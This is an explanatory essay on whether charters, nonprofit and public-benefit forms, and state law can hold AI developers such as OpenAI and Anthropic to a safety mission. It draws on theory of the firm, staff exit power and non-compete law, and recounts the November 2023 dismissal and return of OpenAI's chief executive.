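# Can corporate charters or state law bind AI developers to a safety mission?

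## What it means to bind a company to a mission

Several companies that develop advanced AI have written a public mission into their founding documents and set up boards or trusts to protect it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit to make AI benefit humanity as a whole. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a for-profit company with a public purpose and a trust that elects most of its board. Both have raised billions of dollars from investors, who may someday want something the mission rules out. The founders wrote their documents to settle that conflict in advance, but whether the documents can do so depends partly on law and partly on who holds power inside the company.

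### Who decides what in a corporation

A corporation is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and employ people in its own name. Shareholders own its stock and elect its directors. The directors, acting as a board, hire and fire the chief executive and other officers, approve budgets and decide on large steps such as a sale of the company. Officers run the business from day to day. Besides electing the board, shareholders vote on few things, mainly mergers and changes to the founding documents. Employees do not get a vote by virtue of their jobs.

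Venture capital firms that invest in young technology companies usually buy preferred shares and take board seats, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Together they often hold most of the votes, which gives them a large say in who runs the company. OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately departed from this pattern.

The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the legal document that creates a corporation and sets its purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights. Changing it ordinarily takes a vote of the board and then of the shareholders. Bylaws rank below the charter and cover procedures, such as how long directors serve and how meetings run. They are easier to change, but they can affect who protects a company's mission. In late 2025 the new parent company of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's rewrote its subsidiary's bylaws to impose a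 retroactive nine-year term limit on the independent directors, whose job was to protect the brand's social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that the change made the board's chair and two of her colleagues ineligible to serve. The directors have gone to court over it.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a defined beneficiary or purpose. In an ordinary business corporation, they owe that duty to the corporation and its shareholders, which limits how much profit they can give up for safety. A founder who wants the board to give up more has to change what the duty serves, who picks the directors, or both.

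Three legal forms bind a company to a mission in different ways. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not distribute profits to the people who control it. Its directors serve the purpose in its charter and commonly choose their own successors. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit. In a purpose trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustees hold property or powers for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries.

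Fried and Reiter use "guardians" to mean directors or trustees whom investors do not choose and who may put the mission ahead of profit. Many foundations control companies, but guardians rarely have power over profit-seeking investors whose interests clash sharply with the mission. Fried and Reiter found only three firms where they do: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Permission, requirement and enforcement

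A founding document can commit directors to a mission at three strengths. The weakest permits them to favour the mission over profit, and the next requires them to. The commitment is strongest when someone outside the board also has standing to enforce that requirement, meaning the legal right to bring that particular claim to court.

Suppose a company has promised not to release any product until its own testers have cleared it as safe. The tests on a new model are running late, and a rival plans to launch next month. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that having the best model on the market early brings a "very clear economic advantage," but that more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe.

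If the documents merely permit delay, the directors can postpone a launch, and a shareholder who sues them over the lost sales will struggle to win. The directors can also go ahead with the launch. Nobody has a legal complaint either way, so whether the company keeps its promise depends only on the directors' resolve when they vote.

If a company's governing documents require it to delay a launch, directors who launch anyway have breached their duty. But the breach has no legal consequence unless someone can take it to court, and the people an unsafe product might hurt usually cannot. Shareholders may be able to sue, but they gain the most from an early launch. If an enforcer with no stake in the sales can also sue, a judge can forbid the release, and the directors know this when they vote on whether to launch.

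On this scale, a PBC is closer to permission than its name suggests. Israel called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate", and knew of no way for the public to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the mission. A nonprofit is at the strong end. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, explains why: the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe a duty to the public, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce it. The signatories opposed a reorganisation of OpenAI, but on this point they were describing ordinary charity law.

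The legal scholar Gadinis (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in lecture slides that legal form "widens the freedom to choose" but never guarantees the choice. This describes a PBC well but a charity less well, because the state can sue a charity's directors if they abandon its purpose. Even then, enforcement requires a purpose written precisely enough to breach. It is easy to check whether a company has followed "No release before the testers sign off", but a capable lawyer could defend either delaying or launching under "Benefits all of humanity".

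### Two meanings of "state law", and two kinds of charter

"State law" can mean the corporate and charity law of the American states, which governs how companies are formed and what duties their directors owe. Delaware has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because the founders incorporated it there, and California has authority because the nonprofit has significant operations there. "State law" can also mean the AI safety statutes that some states have passed. Corporate and charity law can hold a company to a mission only if its founders chose one, while a safety statute applies to every developer within its scope, whatever the developer's charter says.

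The word "charter" is similarly confusing. The OpenAI Charter, which OpenAI published in 2018, is a statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation, though parts of it read like law ("Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"). It also makes an unusual pledge that OpenAI would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger for the pledge.

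The form of such a statement does not stop a company from writing a new one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) pointed out that they do not mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", which commits the company to announcing changes but does not limit them. The 2018 text was still on the company's website that June, so its standing is unclear. Principles can, however, gain legal force from another document, and for some years the 2018 principles did.

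### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2023

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They did not want Google, a company answerable to shareholders, to be the one to build AGI. Early tax filings reviewed by Fortune (2026) give the goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The backers spoke of $1 billion, but Not for Private Gain puts donations at $130.5 million. Under the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, its directors were also its only members, so nobody else could elect or remove them.

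The wording of the mission has changed since. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reported that the tax filing for 2022 referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", while the filing for 2024 omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The purpose clause in the nonprofit's charter has legal force, whereas a tax form only describes the mission. The open letter quotes that clause as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which at most implies safety.

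By 2019 donations were not enough. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and in "attracting and retaining talented people", and that no existing legal structure suited it. Its leaders therefore created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that they called a "capped-profit" company, and moved most of the staff into it. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the partnership. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and investors elected no one to that board. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions, including those about payouts, where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

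Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and committed up to $13 billion in all, without receiving a board seat. Accounts of what it got in return differ. Fried and Reiter say it received 49% of OpenAI Global, LLC, the operating company beneath the nonprofit, while Fan and Nguyen say it received the right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until Microsoft had recovered a certain part of its investment.

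Returns for the first round of investors were capped at 100 times the investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after that money had earned $1 billion. If the stake eventually earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated these with each investor and expected them to be lower. Yet people often repeat the first-round figure of 100 as if it applied to everyone, and Business Standard applied it to Microsoft. Whatever the cap, an investor far below it has the same reasons to want profit as any other investor. The cap settled who would own an enormous fortune if the company made one, but it did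 little to steer the company before then.

The contracts addressed conduct more directly. Every investor in the operating company received a notice, reproduced by Fried and Reiter, that advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. The company's operating agreement, the main governing document of a limited liability company, gave the mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter precedence "over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI created that duty by contract, as Not for Private Gain observes in a follow-up letter, and the contract gave the Charter's principles some legal force.

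By 2023, OpenAI had a charitable purpose in its charter, directors whom investors could not remove, two attorneys general with power to enforce the purpose, and investors who had agreed in writing that the purpose came before their interests. A much stronger commitment would be hard to create with private documents. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that the structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission. Six months later, the board tried to dismiss him and failed. The structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a PBC still controlled by the nonprofit, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

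### The claim that staff can defeat any document

Some of the people who knew OpenAI's commitments best had left well before then. All seven founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written most of the OpenAI Charter. They left in 2021 and started a competitor, and no clause in OpenAI's documents prevented them from doing so.

OpenAI's employees, like its investors, had signed agreements that the mission came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. The agreements covered employees' financial interests but did not oblige them to stay at the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, calls such people "superstakeholders", meaning non-investors with a large stake in the firm's future profits, such as employees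 paid in equity. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic moved influence away from shareholders but left their missions exposed to superstakeholders, in an industry that relies unusually heavily on scarce talent.

That worry can be extended into a general thesis that staff can defeat any governance document by leaving. A charter binds a corporation and its directors, but an AI developer's value lies largely in the people who can build the next model, and they are free to go. If enough of them would rather leave than accept what the mission demands, directors who insist on it will be left with little more than the company's name and office leases while the work continues at a rival. This holds whether the document permits or requires directors to pursue the mission, and whether or not it can be enforced, because neither a board nor an attorney general can make researchers stay. On this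 view, only regulation that also covers the firm they would leave for, or trust in the people in charge, can bind a developer to a safety mission.

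## How staff who can leave gain power over a firm

Whether staff can defeat any governance document depends on what the owner of a company controls. Economists have studied this for decades, using printers, yachts and advertising agencies as examples. Their work explains how a board can control everything a company owns and still be unable to direct the company's work.

### Ownership covers assets, not people

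No contract can cover every situation. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that ownership matters because the owner decides in the cases a contract leaves out. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract has no provision for one, so the owner of the printing press gets to decide, and can refuse or hold out for a larger share of the profit. Residual control rights are the rights to decide how an asset is used in every case that contracts do not cover.

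Grossman and Hart defined a firm as the assets it owns or controls. For them, the important difference between an insurance company's sales employees and independent agents is that only the agents own their client lists. The salespeople themselves are not among the firm's assets in either case.

Owning things can still give someone power over people. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduced ownership to the right to exclude others from an asset. Workers who need a machine to be productive will try to please whoever can keep them from using it.

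The main example is set on a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, but the skill is useful only on this yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to split the 240 equally with the skipper and the tycoon. His share would be 80, which is less than he spent, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, and the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone. His share of 120 covers the cost, so he learns the cuisine. The chef therefore serves the tycoon better when the tycoon owns the asset the chef works with.

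To keep the arithmetic simple, Hart and Moore assumed that no other yachts were nearby. If the owner of a second yacht needed a cook, the chef could work there instead, and being able to lock him out would give the first owner much less power over him. AI researchers are closer to this second situation, because several companies have large clusters of AI chips and most of what a researcher learns at one is useful at the others.

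A charter and a board determine who exercises the residual control rights over an AI developer's assets. The most valuable assets are the model weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on), the code, the data and the contracts for computing power. Although the board can lock researchers out of all these assets, it cannot force them to work for the firm.

### Power from access

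In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued that people inside a firm can gain power without owning anything, through access to its critical resources. These are scarce and valuable, such as an idea, a tool or a customer relationship. Someone with access can specialise around the resource and become hard to replace. Rajan and Zingales thought this could motivate people better than ownership, because an employee gains the power only by making the right investment.

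Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, illustrated the idea with a brokerage firm that gives a new broker a list of leads. At first the firm can take the list back and lose nothing. If the broker turns the leads into clients who trust him, the firm needs those relationships and cannot simply reassign them. A researcher at an AI developer gains power in a similar way. On the first day the company grants access to unpublished training methods and a large computing cluster. Two years later the researcher knows which experiments failed and why, and will keep that knowledge even if the company cancels the login. Rajan and Zingales treated this danger as part of production itself, because an entrepreneur needs other people's help and anyone with enough access to help can also take some of the value.

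The advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi shows what can happen when owners overlook this. In 1994 American fund managers with about 30% of its shares opposed a generous option package for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. They were within their rights, but Saatchi left. Several key executives soon resigned and joined him and his brother Charles in a rival agency, which won many important accounts. The original firm was seriously damaged and later changed its name.

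In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales linked such cases to the growing ease of raising money. When capital was scarce, a team that wanted to break away could not afford the equipment, so it stayed. Once investors would finance almost any credible team, people no longer had to stay for the parent company's equipment. Rajan and Zingales cited the business scholar Amar Bhide, who found that the founders of 71% of the firms on a list of fast-growing young American companies had exploited an opportunity their previous employer created.

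People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, or they can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and he argued that loyalty makes people slower to leave and readier to speak up. Managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who could soon leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* analyses these choices with game theory. In his model, leaving involves a loss, and leaders can prevent it by choosing a policy that members can accept. Speaking up also involves a loss, but it gets members a share of what everyone gains when they stay. Staff with good alternatives can therefore change policy without anyone resigning.

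### A worked example

Suppose a company is worth 100 if it grows fast and 70 if it shows restraint for safety. Its staff own 25% of the shares, worth 25 under fast growth and 17.5 under restraint. A rival offers to hire the whole team for 20 in total. If they accept, the company and any shares they keep will be worth almost nothing.

Staff get 25 under growth and 17.5 under restraint, and they would get 20 by leaving, so they stay only if the firm pursues growth. The board's charter may put safety first, and the board has the legal right to order restraint, but it would lose its staff by doing so.

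The threat works only because the rival's offer lies between 17.5 and 25. If the rival offered 15, the staff would stay even under restraint, and if it offered 30, they would leave whatever the board decided. The width of this range is the staff's share times the cost of restraint, here 25% of 30, or 7.5. So the more a mission costs in lost growth, the wider the range of offers that can defeat it.

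This can happen even if no one on the staff is hostile to the mission. The example does assume that staff care only about money and that no safety law restrains the rival. Changing either assumption can remove the threat.

### Paying staff so that they don't mind restraint

Now suppose the company takes back the shares and pays the staff a fixed 21 whether it chooses growth or restraint. This is more than the rival's 20, so they stay either way, and the board can choose freely. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that salaried employees may even prefer caution, since they could lose their jobs if a risky strategy failed and would not share in the gains if it succeeded.

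On paper, fixed pay costs the other owners little. They keep 49, compared with 52.5 if the staff had stayed under restraint for their shares alone, and the loss of 3.5 saves the company. But a company "worth 70" does not have 21 in the bank to pay its staff, because most of its value lies in profits it hopes to make later. The Harvard chapter explains that start-ups pay scarce specialists in shares because they earn too little to pay them in cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. A developer that switched to fixed pay would have to raise the money from investors. They would want a return on it, so the pressure for growth would come from them instead of the staff. The rival could also raise its offer to 22, and the company would have to find more cash.

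The chapter suggests paying employees in shares and giving them more at the end of a period, typically three years, if the company has met its safety goals and avoided accidents. In the invented company, staff could receive 21% of the shares under growth and 30% under restraint. Either holding is worth 21, and the company needs no cash.

| How the company pays its staff | Staff receive under growth | Staff receive under restraint | Other owners keep under growth | Other owners keep under restraint |
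|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the shares | 25 | 20, from the rival | 75 | almost nothing |
| Fixed pay of 21 | 21 | 21 | 79 | 49 |
| 21% of the shares under growth, 30% under restraint | 21 | 21 | 79 | 49 |

However, someone has to judge whether the company showed restraint, and that person would have great influence over everyone's pay. A board that had drifted from the mission would be a poor judge, so the chapter proposes an outside referee instead, modelled on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Timing is harder to fix. If the harm from research appears ten years later, shares that pay out after three years will not discourage anyone from doing it, and few recruits would accept a ten-year wait.

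The chapter also discusses raising the cash through unusual kinds of debt. One is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Another is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's holding. Either could pay for salaries, but would need wealthy buyers or institutions willing to accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and there are few of these.

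### When a threat to leave is credible

The example assumes the rival's offer. In practice, a credible threat to leave depends on an employer that can hire a whole team at short notice and give it the equipment to continue its work. A team that threatens to found its own company must first raise money, so a board can hold out and hope the team gives up.

The staff also have to act together. An engineer who resigns alone does the company little harm, and the colleagues who stay keep their shares in a working business. Each person's decision therefore depends on what they expect the others to do. A popular leader helps, because people can expect one another to follow the same person. A public list of names also helps, such as the open letter that OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023. In the Saatchi case, according to Rajan and Zingales, clients and associates relied on the chairman's talents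 and would have been much less productive without him, which gave them a reason to follow him.

Staff also need knowledge they can use at other firms. Chicago Booth's account gives the example of a machinist who works on a lathe that only the aircraft industry uses. His skill is tied to that industry, but he can take it to any firm within it. A clerk who has mastered one company's own ordering system cannot use that skill elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers' skills are much more like the machinist's, though a researcher who has spent years on one company's internal tools will lose some time learning new ones after a move.

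Finally, staff must be able to afford to lose their shares. Companies usually hand over shares in instalments, a process known as vesting, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Rajan and Zingales described delayed vesting as additional "glue". It is less effective at keeping staff when a rival offers to replace the lost shares, or when staff have already sold some of their holdings. In February 2024 OpenAI arranged for employees to sell shares to an investment firm at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The Harvard chapter gives the increase as nearly 300%, but the two valuations imply about 176%. Someone who sold at that price could afford to resign, whether on principle or for better pay elsewhere.

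Vesting also creates a problem for a board with a mission, because the shares that keep people at the company lose value when the board chooses restraint. If a decision threatens to make the shares worthless, they no longer give anyone a reason to stay.

### Non-compete law in California and Britain

An employer might try to keep its staff with a non-compete clause, which forbids an employee to work for a rival for some time after leaving. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and such clauses are almost always unenforceable in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession", with limited exceptions. It requires courts to read the rule broadly and to void non-compete clauses in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored".

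A company cannot escape the rule by having people sign elsewhere. Section 16600.5, reproduced on FindLaw, makes such contracts unenforceable wherever and whenever the parties signed them, and forbids employers from trying to enforce them. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* for the 2023 act that added the section, the legislature reasoned that California has a strong interest in the freedom of people its employers want to hire, whichever state they live in. A Delaware charter does not avoid the rule either, because Delaware's authority over a company's internal affairs does not extend to its employees' freedom to work in California.

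The main exception is for the sale of a business. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, says that someone who sells the goodwill of a business can generally agree not to compete with the buyer within a specific area. An AI developer that buys a start-up can therefore bind the founders who sell it to a non-compete agreement, but not the researchers it hires in the ordinary way.

California courts will still act against former employees who use trade secrets or other protected information without permission, according to Trellis' *Non-Solicitation Clauses in California*. A researcher may not copy model weights, source code or a confidential list of training settings and take them to a rival. But researchers may use their general skill and experience, which account for much of their value. Knowing that an approach is a dead end can also save a rival months of work, and a former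 employer would find it hard to prove that anyone had used that knowledge. The law therefore protects files better than know-how, and even a successful lawsuit would not bring the researcher back to work.

British law gives employers more control over departing staff. Courts there will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have one in their contracts, typically lasting around six months, according to Boys & Maughan's *Government Seeks Views on Reform of Non-Compete Clauses*. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind has put some of its researchers under non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Few rivals would plan a mass hiring around people who must wait a year to start, because the next model will be out by then.

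That may change. In November 2025 the British government published the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* lists the options as a limit on length, a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, and a ban below a threshold combined with a three-month limit above it. A complete ban would bring Britain close to California's position. One suggestion for the threshold was £125,140 a year, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025), and a senior AI researcher earns more than that. A ban only below that threshold would free millions of people but not the senior researchers whose departure could empty an AI laboratory. Earlier governments had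 also considered reform, and in 2016 ministers concluded that non-compete clauses were "a valuable and necessary tool", according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*.

A non-compete helps a board protect a mission only temporarily. It weakens employees' threat to join a rival next week, which may be enough to get the board through a crisis, but it does not oblige them to do good work in the meantime.

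### Moves and pay since 2025

Rajan and Zingales proposed that companies should disclose how well they retain their key employees, since so much of a firm's value now depends on it. AI developers rarely disclose this, so the public evidence is mostly individual cases and claims by interested parties.

In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Several researchers did move from OpenAI to Meta that summer, but one of them, Lucas Beyer, denied that his group had received such a sum. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, so his figure is weak evidence of what researchers were paid.

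Some large companies now hire a start-up's leading people without buying the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection, a maker of chatbots, together with most of its staff, and paid the company around $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. A month later Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to the technology of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers, but took no stake in the company. Within days, another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf.

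These deals come close to the emptied firm in the worked example. They show that a rival will pay billions for a team and leave the company behind, and they are good evidence that the team's knowledge is portable. But the example exaggerates, because Windsurf was still worth something to a buyer without its leaders. The deals were also friendly, in that the start-ups' own leaders negotiated them and the payments compensated investors. None of them involved staff who used the threat of leaving to overrule a board.

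Investors also fund staff who leave to start their own companies. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had released a product. Such startups have no special protection against losing their own staff. Six months after the raise, two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI.

### The slower route

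Staff can change a company's direction without threatening to leave. Researchers at an AI developer often have some say in what they work on. If the most talented choose projects that lead to products, because products raise the value of their shares or because the work is more exciting, safety research is left to less talented researchers. The board may not notice, because safety research still receives its intended budget.

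Management cannot easily correct this by giving orders. Chicago Booth's account describes banks that tried to make loan officers share client relationships with colleagues so the banks could sell those clients other services. The officers often responded with subtle sabotage. Banks that understood the situation first negotiated with the officers over who "owned" the client. A research director told to delay a popular project could resist in similar ways, such as by assigning too few people to carry out the order or saying that the safety tests need another rewrite.

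Recruitment makes the drift harder to reverse. Employees interview candidates, recommend friends and describe the company to outsiders. A firm known for fast growth and valuable shares will attract people who want both, and a few years later they will choose the next recruits. The Harvard chapter adds that people who doubt the warnings about AI may prefer companies with higher pay and fewer rules, which would limit how many such people a cautious firm can hire.

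Departures can have a similar effect. Hirschman observed that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so it loses the people most likely to have forced an improvement. This may have happened at OpenAI. Fried and Reiter write that, after the 2023 crisis, the firm's apparently most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start ventures that could compete with it. Each may have had good reasons to leave, but the staff who remained were on average less likely to object.

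A charter does little to prevent this, because no single act breaches it. Rajan and Zingales thought that Saatchi & Saatchi's directors should have stepped in years earlier and decided who reported to whom and which executives saw which clients, so that the agency didn't depend on any one person. An AI developer's board could similarly spread knowledge of the training process across several teams. That would take detailed, continuous work, and a part-time board of outsiders would struggle to do it against the wishes of the managers it relies on for information.

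### Researchers also need computers

The best objection is that an AI researcher cannot do much without a computing cluster. An advertising executive can start again with a telephone and a few loyal clients, but training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and the money to run them, and a departing team leaves behind the weights, code and data. On this view, power returns to the owner, who can lock people out, as in Hart and Moore's theory, and AI developers resemble the industrial firms of the early twentieth century more than Saatchi & Saatchi. According to Chicago Booth's account, employees of those industrial firms obeyed because they had little choice, since almost nobody would finance a newcomer against companies of that size.

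Fast innovation may also protect the incumbent. Rajan and Zingales argued that a company is hard to steal from if it innovates fast and has a large core of staff who specialise in its way of working. By the time a breakaway group has hired the people it lacks and set itself up, the technology it took may be obsolete.

The objection is right about who can make a credible threat. A few researchers with no backer cannot persuade most of a leading AI developer's staff to leave, and even a large group needs one of the handful of companies with chips to spare. But those companies compete with one another, and the deals of 2024 and 2025 show that they want to hire such people. If the people who could build the next model leave, the board still has the weights of the last one, but weights that nobody improves soon fall behind and lose value.

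Developers often don't own the computers they use, so the right to exclude others from them belongs to a supplier. The Harvard chapter quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. A supplier that also holds a stake in future profits has much the same interest in growth as staff who hold shares, and the chapter counts both as superstakeholders for this reason. In the worked example, the rival that offers 20 could be the company that rents computers to the board. Scarce computing power would then strengthen the team's threat to leave, because the same firm could hire the team and refuse to supply whoever stayed.

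So the objection would be strongest if a developer owned its data centres, or had long contracts that suppliers could not easily end, and its board controlled them free of investors' influence. The board could then keep the chips when a team left, and the team would have to find others elsewhere. But this takes enormous capital, and the investors who provide it usually want influence in return.

### When models do the research

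AI developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, which could shift power from staff to investors. *The Corporation in Finance* (Rajan, 2012) argues that an entrepreneur who wants outside finance must eventually standardise the business and make everyone in it replaceable, including herself. Investors can then control the firm, because it will survive a change of staff. A model that can do a researcher's job would be an extreme case of this standardisation.

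In the worked example, the firm was worth almost nothing once the team had left. Suppose instead that models could do enough of the work for the firm to be worth 50 without the team. The board could then choose restraint, accept the resignations and go on directing a company that still functioned. The staff could still leave, but their threat to do so would lose most of its force, because models whose weights the company can own would do much of the work.

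This would not help the board if rivals had models just as good. A small group of departing staff could use those models to rebuild their old work quickly, without hundreds of their colleagues. Automation may also concentrate staff power in fewer people before it removes that power. As long as some decisions still need human judgement, such as which experiments are worth running, the few people who make them become more critical than anyone was before. They would also find it easier to act together, since a group of ten could agree in person without the open letter that several hundred employees would need.

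If models eventually replaced those people too, control would pass to whoever could deny others access to the models and chips. That could equally be a board with a mission, an investor or a supplier of computing power. Employees who wanted to hold a company to its safety mission would also lose their leverage, because their resignations would hurt the company no more than anyone else's.

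## The test of November 2023: OpenAI's board against its staff

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the company's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft. Five days after his dismissal, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. The case resembles the worked example in that the board had full legal control, the team had shares in future growth, and another company was ready to hire the whole team.

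Much of the evidence comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in the spring of 2026, where the people involved testified under oath. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported the verdict that May. The witnesses were recalling events from more than two years earlier, and several had an interest in how those events were portrayed. Altman was a defendant. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had left to start competing companies.

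### The board's power and its reasons

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. At the time, any four directors could dismiss both the chief executive and a fellow director, and nobody else had a vote. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the papers on 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

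OpenAI (2023) announced the next day that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. The announcement gave no examples and did not cite safety as a reason for the dismissal. It also noted that the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

The directors had more evidence than they published. Sutskever had spent months collecting it, according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He put it in a 52-page memo, and much of the material came from Murati. McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it needed managers who kept the board informed. Directors who meet a few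 times a year and cannot trust the chief executive have no good way to tell whether the company is following its mission.

One complaint involved a specific safety measure. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever had included the matter in his memo, but later said under oath that he knew of it only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

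David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, said that a nonprofit board could not accept a release without review, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Musk's side could prove the facts. Even if those facts are true, the directors responded by removing Sam Altman, whom they no longer trusted to tell them about tests and releases, rather than by ordering a new test or stopping a release.

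### From Friday to Wednesday

The directors told Altman he was fired on a video call at noon on Friday, without Brockman present. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. He was supposed to stay on as an employee but resigned within hours. Three more people left that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

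Microsoft, the largest investor, had heard the news only minutes before the public. It declared its support for OpenAI and Murati, but Fried and Reiter write that in private it pressed hard for Altman's return. So did the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's senior managers argued his case to the board.

In one of these talks Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of breaching their fiduciary duty. He told them it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". A director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". Fried and Reiter take both quotations from the New York Times and do not name the director. When lawyers questioned Sutskever, he remembered the exchange and said the director was Toner.

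By Sunday Murati was working to bring Altman back and had even rehired him. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. The four directors wrote to staff that their decision was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things looked good or bad, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." When he asked whether to send the directors a letter from the staff, she told him it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" as long as Altman did not have his hand on artificial general intelligence.

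Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone from OpenAI. On Monday the staff published their letter, which said they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

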